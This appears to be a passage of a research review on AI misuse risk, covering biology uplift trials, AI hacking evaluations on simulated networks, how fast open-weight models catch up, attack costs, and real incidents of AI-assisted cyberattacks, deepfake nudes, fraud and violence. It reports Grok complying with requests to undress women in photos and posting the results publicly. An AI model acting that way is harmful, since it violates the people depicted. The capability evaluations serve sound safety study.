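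AI models don't yet reliably choose the right next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but hadn't seen that it mattered. A person with some experience might be able to give such hints, but a novice couldn't.

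Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of state programs is still good evidence that experience matters for ambitious work with unpredictable organisms, but it is weaker evidence about simpler projects or people who can ask for advice at every step. Active Site's participants found video more useful than AI for learning hands-on technique, but they already had both. Judgment about unfamiliar problems seems to be the barrier most likely to last, though it too could weaken as models improve.

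### Whether help for experts matters more

AI companies have tested experts more often than novices, almost always on written work. In a 2025 Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates planned the reconstruction of a virus and scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In a similar Anthropic trial of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, participants with the model earned an average of 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet.

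Their plans still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of those results. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, so progress from model to model has been uneven. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by AI. An expert might correct some of these mistakes in a laboratory, but a written trial can't measure that.

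Anthropic uses two thresholds that roughly match the two sides of the dispute. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the second threshold but could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

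Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches the same conclusion about the second threshold and, as a precaution, treats the first as crossed. Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 for helpfulness, which on Anthropic's scale means it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a zero. The model's weaknesses included poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

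The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, from its system card as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams using the model had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. Graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, and 27 of the 32 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time allowed without it. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders' estimate is also less reliable than a comparison with teams that had no AI would be.

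If the estimate is right, two days of work replaced three weeks. That could matter even if AI gave experts no new abilities, because Righetti estimates that fewer would-be attackers give up when the work takes less time. But the saving applies to research and planning, and laboratory work may take most of the time in a real project.

Several arguments support giving experts more attention than novices. Experts need less help to reach a dangerous level of ability, can ask more precise questions, and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. In the risk chain model, they are also the greater danger when an attack has many steps. The evidence that experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers is mixed. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, trained biologists predicted the effects of an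 organism outside their field. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because false answers misled them. The difference could have been due to chance, but scientific training evidently doesn't protect people from bad advice in an unfamiliar field.

There are so many novices that even a small improvement in their success rate could add many capable people, and nobody can monitor everyone with a laptop the way an employer can monitor a laboratory. But most novices would first have to get materials and equipment, which Active Site's participants received for free. So far, the trials give more reason to worry about people with some training than about novices, because trained people can use AI's written advice and already know how to work in a laboratory.

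Tests of novices could also give a late warning, since AI might make experts dangerous years before it does the same for beginners. Tests of experts have problems too. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's latest judgment about the second threshold but complains that the company hasn't explained what score would have changed that judgment. He also doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's decision depends mostly on the model having shown weak judgment and ideas in tests run by people. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the second threshold newer than one introduced in May 2026.

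Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of AI with experienced people in a real laboratory. Active Site has suggested extending its method to doctoral students. If most participants could complete the tasks, such a trial would need far fewer of them, because the main measure would no longer depend on four or five successes. Some tasks would still have to be hard enough that some participants would fail without AI, or AI could not raise the success rate.

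## Tests of AI hacking ability and how fast it spreads

Unlike the laboratory work in the biology trials, which people had to do, most of a cyberattack can be carried out by an AI agent alone, so researchers usually test hacking ability by giving the AI a target and leaving it alone. At the start of 2026, no public model had finished a practice attack that AISI had built around a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed.

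### Contest problems

Many hacking tests imitate capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. A computer can grade the result by checking whether the AI produced the text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 short problems, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight need more than ten years in the field.

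Other tests use real flaws. ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 past flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for the stages it reaches.

Contest problems leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. Somebody has already chosen the target and made sure it has a flaw, and nobody is watching for intruders. The tests also concentrate on attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking tests, only one of which explicitly measured defense.

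A test also stops showing which models are better once several score near the maximum. AISI has tried to avoid this by estimating a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) that a model completes with 80% reliability. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models that spring beat the faster trend. But AISI limited how much computing each model could use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, without the limit, models would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a reliable time horizon.

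### People with and without AI

RAND tested whether AI helps people hack, using the same basic method as the biology trials. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) recounts that participants had up to eight hours for the harder contest problems and could ask the best chatbots of August 2025 for help. AI made no statistically significant difference. Even participants with some security background almost never solved the harder problems.

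In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same problems to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs on its user's computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real security knowledge, and mostly just restarted it when it got stuck.

They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these problems. That seems likely, but no novices took part in the second test, and a novice might choose a bad target or stop at the first error message. The two tests also used different models in different ways, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting the AI act on its own. Within eight months, the original trial would have badly misled someone deciding whether to release a model.

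### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Testers record how many steps a model completes on average and how often it reaches the end. Long attacks test a separate ability, because a model that can solve each step in isolation may still lose track of its plan.

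AISI compared seven models on this range with the same budget of 10 million tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With a larger budget, the best single run reached step 22. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole range.

The Last Ones was designed to have a workable attack route, and the attacker starts with access to the network. No defenders respond, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of defenders by adding AI agents that protect the network. Without them, AI attackers had success rates of 41 to 100% across several sets of simulated networks. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, the attacker failed to take over any of its 15 computers. On a company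 network, the attacker needed three times as long and compromised 45% fewer computers.

A smaller model that can run on an organization's own equipment did at least as well. On the company network, it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. These are only a few scenarios, but they suggest that results from empty ranges overstate the danger to organizations that monitor their networks. Those results may be more realistic for a dental practice, where probably nobody monitors the network.

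### Zero Energy

AISI designed its hardest range, Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the network follows many recommended security practices. AISI did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and a technical problem ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model from the second half of 2026, never broke in.

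AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public would have more trouble getting the same help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists other limits. The test network has no security team, cloud systems or real users, and it is smaller than most company networks. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no passwords. This weakens the claim that they got through a well-protected network, but AISI hasn't said how much the extra access helped them.

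The NCSC warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. It also expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though detection helps only if someone responds in time.

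AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. If models keep solving new tests on first use, the tests can show that a model has passed a certain level of ability but not how far it exceeds that level.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organizations. The company said the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI examined the public evidence for each ability separately.

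For exploitation, it combined the hacking tests into one scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached its score in about November. The 90% range is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had said the two models were equally good, based partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

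The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted serious flaws that 21 major organizations had published, and found 142% more in April than the 2025 average and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of computing to organizations that searched their software. The number of flaws found depends on how hard people search as well as on how good their tools are:

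flaws found = effort × flaws found per unit of effort

A count 262% above average could therefore come from 3.6 times as much effort with a tool no better than before. Some evidence supports this explanation. The company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

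Epoch AI concludes that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. People have to check every report, so the model may save more time by raising fewer false alarms and showing which flaws are serious. Cloudflare also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

Defenders can often fix a flaw without writing an attack that uses it. So if Epoch AI is right, the clearest improvement was in an ability that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders still benefit somewhat, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first.

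### How many months open-weight models trail

Researchers measure diffusion lag by finding the earlier closed model whose results best match a new open-weight model's and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this for hacking in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published estimates of general ability, which also covers subjects such as mathematics and science.

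| Open-weight model | What testers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking problems (AISI) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking problems (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI (2026)) | About 6 months |

AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of the lag in general ability looks similar or slightly longer, but it used different tests and comparisons, so a difference of a month or two means little. AISI has less confidence in its result for simulated networks, because it has only a few. It couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled there because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

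The same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose an open-weight model is six months behind the leading models. If the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every eight months, the open-weight model can handle tasks about 59% as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is 41%. But faster progress doesn't make defenders safer, because whatever the leading models can do now still reaches everyone in six months, and it is more dangerous than it would be if progress were slower.

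### From Claude Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of both on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. People could therefore use a comparable model through Moonshot's service about four months after Mythos 5's release, and download one after about five.

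*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives some of the results. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into Zero Energy. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it.

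Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and two in ten with a rate between about 3% and 56%. But an attacker doesn't need the models to be equally good, and these results leave little doubt that a model anyone can download can complete such attacks.

How fast the ability appears to have spread also depends on the starting date. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which selected organizations had been using since April. Defenders in those organizations therefore had nearly seven months with this level of ability before the Kimi weights came out, while other defenders had less time. AISI published its comparison on December 8, after the weights were released, so defenders who waited for it got no advance warning.

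The lag is shorter if one success is enough. In July, about three months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, the earlier Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

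An unreliable model can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep retrying. If each attempt has an independent one in ten chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a test range with no defenders, those attempts cost only money, but on a real network each failure could alert the defenders.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match it between about March and June 2027. The NCSC is more cautious and expects this sometime in 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so, but one case is weak evidence that open-weight models will repeat later jumps.

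### What it costs to run an attack

The price of a given level of hacking ability has fallen quickly, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues modeled. In July, AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on problems that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 98% less. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a successful attack was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

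The 98% figure probably exaggerates the general trend. Opus 4.5 was an expensive model, and some American companies sell cheap ones. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model, DeepSeek cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test. AISI also used advertised prices, and the problems that two models always solve are likely to be the easier ones.

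Someone using a model through a company's service needs only a laptop and a way to pay. Running a leading open-weight model privately takes much more equipment. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Running it would require a server with several of the most advanced AI chips, which few individuals own.

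Most individuals would therefore have to rent such a server or use the model through someone else's service. A company that runs the service can monitor its customers and refuse some of them, so some control over who uses the model remains even after the weights are public. This control is weak because many hosting companies can get the same weights, and some may not check their customers. The NCSC says attackers already use cheap open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

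### Whether running costs favor the rich

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the cost of running the best AI could change whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Most older security software needed little computing, but leading AI models work better when they run longer, which costs more. CNAS mainly worries that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for every system they own, while a well-funded attacker can concentrate on a few valuable targets.

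By the same reasoning, high running costs could keep poorer attackers from using the most powerful attacks for a time. If so, publishing a model's weights would at first add fewer capable attackers than the number of downloads suggests.

AISI's experiments support the premise that spending more helps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. But each further improvement of the same size took another tenfold increase in spending. If an attack costs $85, a government can spend $850 or $8,500 for a better chance of success, but going from $850 to $8,500 adds only about as much progress as going from $85 to $850.

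Newer models improved results much more than larger budgets did. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, average progress on The Last Ones rose almost sixfold from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. An attacker who can't afford to spend ten times as much may only have to wait for the next few models.

At current prices, money is also unlikely to be the main barrier. Successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. The median of $168 for Zero Energy is more than most teenagers would spend on a prank, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who expects a ransom of thousands. Cost may still be the main barrier for harder targets than AISI has tested, such as a large, closely watched network where an attack could take weeks of searching and many failures. Nobody appears to have published the cost of an AI attack on such a target.

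CNAS's concern about defenders fits the evidence better. Suppose a thorough AI search of one system costs $200 and a company has 5,000 different systems. Searching them all costs the company $1 million, and it has to repeat the work as its software changes. An attacker who searches five systems pays $1,000. If the price per search falls, both pay less, but the company still pays a thousand times as much as the attacker.

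Sharing the work reduces this disadvantage, as it did in the 100-flaw model. If software makers search their own programs and send every customer the fixes, a company has to search only the software and settings that nobody else uses.

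## Records of AI misuse in the world

AI models can now break into well-protected practice networks for less than $200, but this doesn't show whether people use them against real hospitals and companies. The evidence on real use comes from police files, breach reports, surveys and AI companies' records of their own customers.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

In February, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged the attacker's own skills to be limited. The firewalls had weak passwords, and the attacker tended to give up on better-protected networks.

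*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, published by Google in May, describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) summarizes Google's next report, from September 8. Criminals who had broken into one organization's cloud systems set up AI agents that collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, with little human involvement. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a group that had been compromising widely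 used open-source software since March, though SiliconANGLE describes the campaign and the group separately. If SecurityWeek is right, these criminals were experienced but short of staff and money, and AI let them work at a scale that usually takes a government's resources.

Software makers were fixing flaws unusually fast. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on November 3 that the maintainers of Linux had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. British officials expected attacks to follow, but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

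Three weeks later the assessment had changed. On November 24, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the rise mainly to freely available attack tools, built for organizations to test their own defenses, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Martin, one of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

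American agencies gave similar accounts. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against government, police and other critical organizations worldwide. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The FBI had already traced attacks with Artex back to August. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no targeted agencies and announced no arrests. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks but gave no number.

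The two British statements from November may describe different things, which could explain why they seem inconsistent. The first was about attacks on the flaws that software makers were patching. The second was about AI-assisted attacks in general, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in those attacks was new. Attackers were finding things like passwords and access keys left exposed years earlier, and apparently didn't need the new flaws. Victims also take time to discover and report a break-in, so a rise that began in September may not have been visible at the start of November.

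### An old harm at a lower price

The autumn attacks mostly did an old kind of harm faster, more persistently and at lower cost. According to the NCSC, the tools relied on known weaknesses and gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

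Making an attack cheaper can do a great deal of damage even if nothing about the attack is new. Suppose that breaking into a small company earns a criminal $5,000 and that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so an attempt earns $50 on average. If each attempt takes $200 worth of the criminal's time, none of these companies is worth attacking, but all of them become worth attacking if AI cuts the cost to $20. Costs can fall gradually for years and then cause a sudden rise in attacks when they drop below the average return from attempting to attack an ordinary target.

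Google's zero-day case from May is a partial exception. But criminals and governments used zero-days long before AI, so even this case shows a rare and expensive kind of attack becoming easier.

There is less evidence that the attackers are newcomers, though some certainly are. In 2024 Japanese police arrested a 25-year-old man with no technical training for making ransomware with the help of AI chatbots, though they found no sign that he had damaged any systems. In 2025 they arrested three teenagers aged 14 to 16 who had used ChatGPT in a scheme to break into accounts at Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. The same year Anthropic described a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written it without AI. But these cases can't show what share of attacks newcomers carry out, and people who get arrested are probably less careful than those who don't. The FBI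 says both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used Artex, and those groups were attacking networks long before it existed.

### Japan's breach reports

A count of AI-assisted attacks would rise sharply if criminals switched from older methods to AI, even if they attacked no more often and did no more harm. A count of all break-ins avoids this problem. Japan has such a count because its privacy regulator requires companies to report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them.

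*Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month from April to June 2026. The number rose over the summer and reached 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The regulator then received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from ten a day in September. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

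A fivefold increase in a month is hard to explain by better record-keeping alone. But one attack can generate many reports. On November 13 somebody broke into a data service run by the company Plaid, which led to breaches at about 2,200 of its business customers, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each customer had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. A private research firm counted 237 breach cases in November, 52 of them at service providers like Plaid. Until the summer, such providers had suffered fewer than ten a month. So attacks on shared services did increase, but the number of attacks has probably risen less than the number of reports.

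The figures also leave out banks and telephone companies. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected counts many people more than once, since Japan has only about half that many inhabitants. The regulator doesn't record whether attackers used AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that people think many of them did. That is plausible because the rise came at about the same time as the British and American warnings, but there is no similar country without access to AI to compare Japan with.

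### Who is counting the attacks

Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted attacks comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Google and Amazon sell security services, so they benefit when customers take the threat seriously. They also sell AI, which gives them a reason to show that they catch people who abuse it. Their reports can still be accurate, and Google's statement that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets was not alarmist. But companies publish their most striking cases and seldom say how many ordinary ones they found or how hard they looked.

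An AI company can also monitor only its own service. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of running open-weight models on computers the group had hacked, where no AI company could see the requests. As attackers move to such models, AI companies will catch a smaller share of misuse, even if misuse is growing.

Better detection can raise the number of recorded AI-assisted attacks even if the actual number stays the same. Martin reports that the NCSC finds the current tools "noisy", meaning easy to notice, and the FBI told organizations what to look for in its alert of November 13. Some attacks that victims now recognize as AI-assisted would have been recorded as ordinary break-ins in the spring. Later tools may be harder to notice, and the count could then fall simply because attackers were getting better at hiding.

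With these reservations, the evidence for a real increase is fairly strong. Agencies in two countries reported it within two weeks of each other, and Japan's count doesn't depend on anyone recognizing that AI was used. The size of the increase and the number of new attackers are much less certain.

### Sexual images made without consent

Fake sexual images are a much clearer case of new people starting to do harm. Making a convincing one used to require skill with photo-editing software and hours of work. "Nudify" apps and websites now make one from an ordinary photograph in moments, for little or no money. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in 2024, his office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

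Many of the new users are children. South Korean police recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. Of the 682 suspects they caught in 2024, 548 were teenagers. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, a court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation for spreading fake nude images of girls they knew. Most of these offenders probably wouldn't have learned photo editing to do this. They had a classmate's picture and a motive, whether cruelty, curiosity or a wish to impress friends, but had mainly lacked the skill.

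Korean cases increased partly because more victims came forward and the police looked harder. In August 2024 the discovery of large chat groups sharing such images caused a national scandal, and the police began a special crackdown. The crackdown is less likely to explain the high share of teenagers, since about three quarters of the suspects in 2023 were teenagers too. But teenagers may be easier to identify, because their victims usually know them.

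Surveys can find cases that are never reported to the police. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the past school year. That figure overstates the number of incidents, since a whole school may hear about one image. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse, asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about their own experience. About one in 17 said somebody had made a fake nude of them, and 2%, or about 24 people, admitted making one of someone else. Those who had made one mostly said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. Because this group is so small and some others probably lied, the survey is better evidence that the tools are easy to find than of how many young people use them.

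The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them taken down, confirmed 51 reports of AI-generated material in 2023 and 245 in 2024. It found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. In 2023, its analysts also found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in a month on a single dark-web forum, though they judged only a minority of those they examined to be criminal. Users of a forum like that were mostly looking for abuse material already, so AI gave them new material and made an old offense easier to commit. This still harms real children, because some of the images show identifiable victims of past abuse.

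The IWF's counts depend on where its analysts search and whether they can recognize an artificial image, which gets harder every year. The counts would also miss a picture that circulates only among students at one school. The jump from 13 videos to 3,440 is too large for these problems to explain, and it coincided with a rapid improvement in video generators.

Another statistic shows how misleading such numbers can be. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from American technology companies, received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it was collecting to train AI models. The images were already on the internet, and the number of reports rose so sharply because Amazon searched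 that data.

### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Grok often complied and posted the result as a public reply. The user didn't have to find a website, install anything or pay, and the picture immediately reached an audience that often included the victim.

The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The two estimates differ partly because they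 cover different periods and define "sexualized" differently. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. It didn't examine the users' requests, so it couldn't say how many images showed real people who had not consented.

Even if only a tenth of CCDH's total were nonconsensual images of real people, that would be 300,000 in 11 days. No earlier count of such images is close to that number, but the output of nudify apps is private, so nobody had been able to count it.

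The surge in picture editing with Grok followed publicity, including a picture of himself in a bikini that X's owner, Elon Musk, posted on December 31. Grok's ability to edit pictures was not much better on January 2 than it had been the week before. Illies and Meijers's point that people can only choose options they know about applies almost literally. Millions of people learned of the option at once and saw others use it without consequences. So the episode lowered the fear of disapproval as well as the skill and effort required. That fear may restrain casual offenders more than fear of the police does.

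X limited the feature to paying customers on January 9. A few days later, after regulators in several countries had opened inquiries and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, X announced a broader block on undressing real people. Some users could have switched to a nudify website. The number who did is unknown, but a user who joined in because it took only one sentence is unlikely to have made that effort.

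The case that AI has added harm is stronger for fake nudes than for cyberattacks, even though the records are no better. A student who can't make a fake nude might spread a rumor or a cruel joke instead, but few substitutes do as much damage. Nudify apps also have almost no defensive use, unlike software that finds security flaws, which a hospital can run on its own network.

### Fraud

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. These totals don't measure the effect of AI alone, though people often quote them that way, because losses were already rising quickly before most people had a chatbot. Reported losses roughly tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. They then doubled over the next three years. Online payments, cryptocurrency and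 large scam compounds in Southeast Asia were already driving fraud upward, and inflation also raises the totals.

Losses reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, while the banking association UK Finance recorded about £1.17 billion stolen through fraud in Britain, almost the same as in 2023. Criminals could use the same AI against victims in both countries. The figures cover different crimes, and British banks were spending heavily on prevention, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from AI, but it does show that any effect in Britain was small enough for other factors to offset.

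The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to count complaints that mentioned AI. There were about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million. That is roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, the closest thing to an official estimate of AI's share. The true share could be much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a program wrote the messages that fooled them. But the figures could also overstate the harm AI added. Some victims may mention AI only because a fake investment scheme claimed to use it, and many of the rest would have been defrauded by someone who didn't use AI.

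Individual cases are better evidence of which barrier fell. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the firm's finance chief, about a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with convincing deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. A video call had been a good way to check that a request was genuine until deepfakes made it unreliable, though Arup itself had changed nothing. A few months later a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive. The executive who took the call asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up. Asking such a question is free, but it protects only people who think to do it.

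In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in a personalized email that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in a generic email. AI made personalized emails much cheaper to produce, so criminals can afford to send thousands of people the kind they once reserved for rich targets.

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reported in January 2026 that scams with financial links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. This 4.5-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of AI, because larger and better-run operations are more likely to buy every kind of tool and would have earned more anyway. Isolating AI's effect would require following the same groups before and after they started using it, and no such study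 seems to exist.

### Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

Police now often search a suspect's chatbot history, and they have found that several attackers asked for help. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT to research explosives. He shot himself before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to the FBI, he too had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

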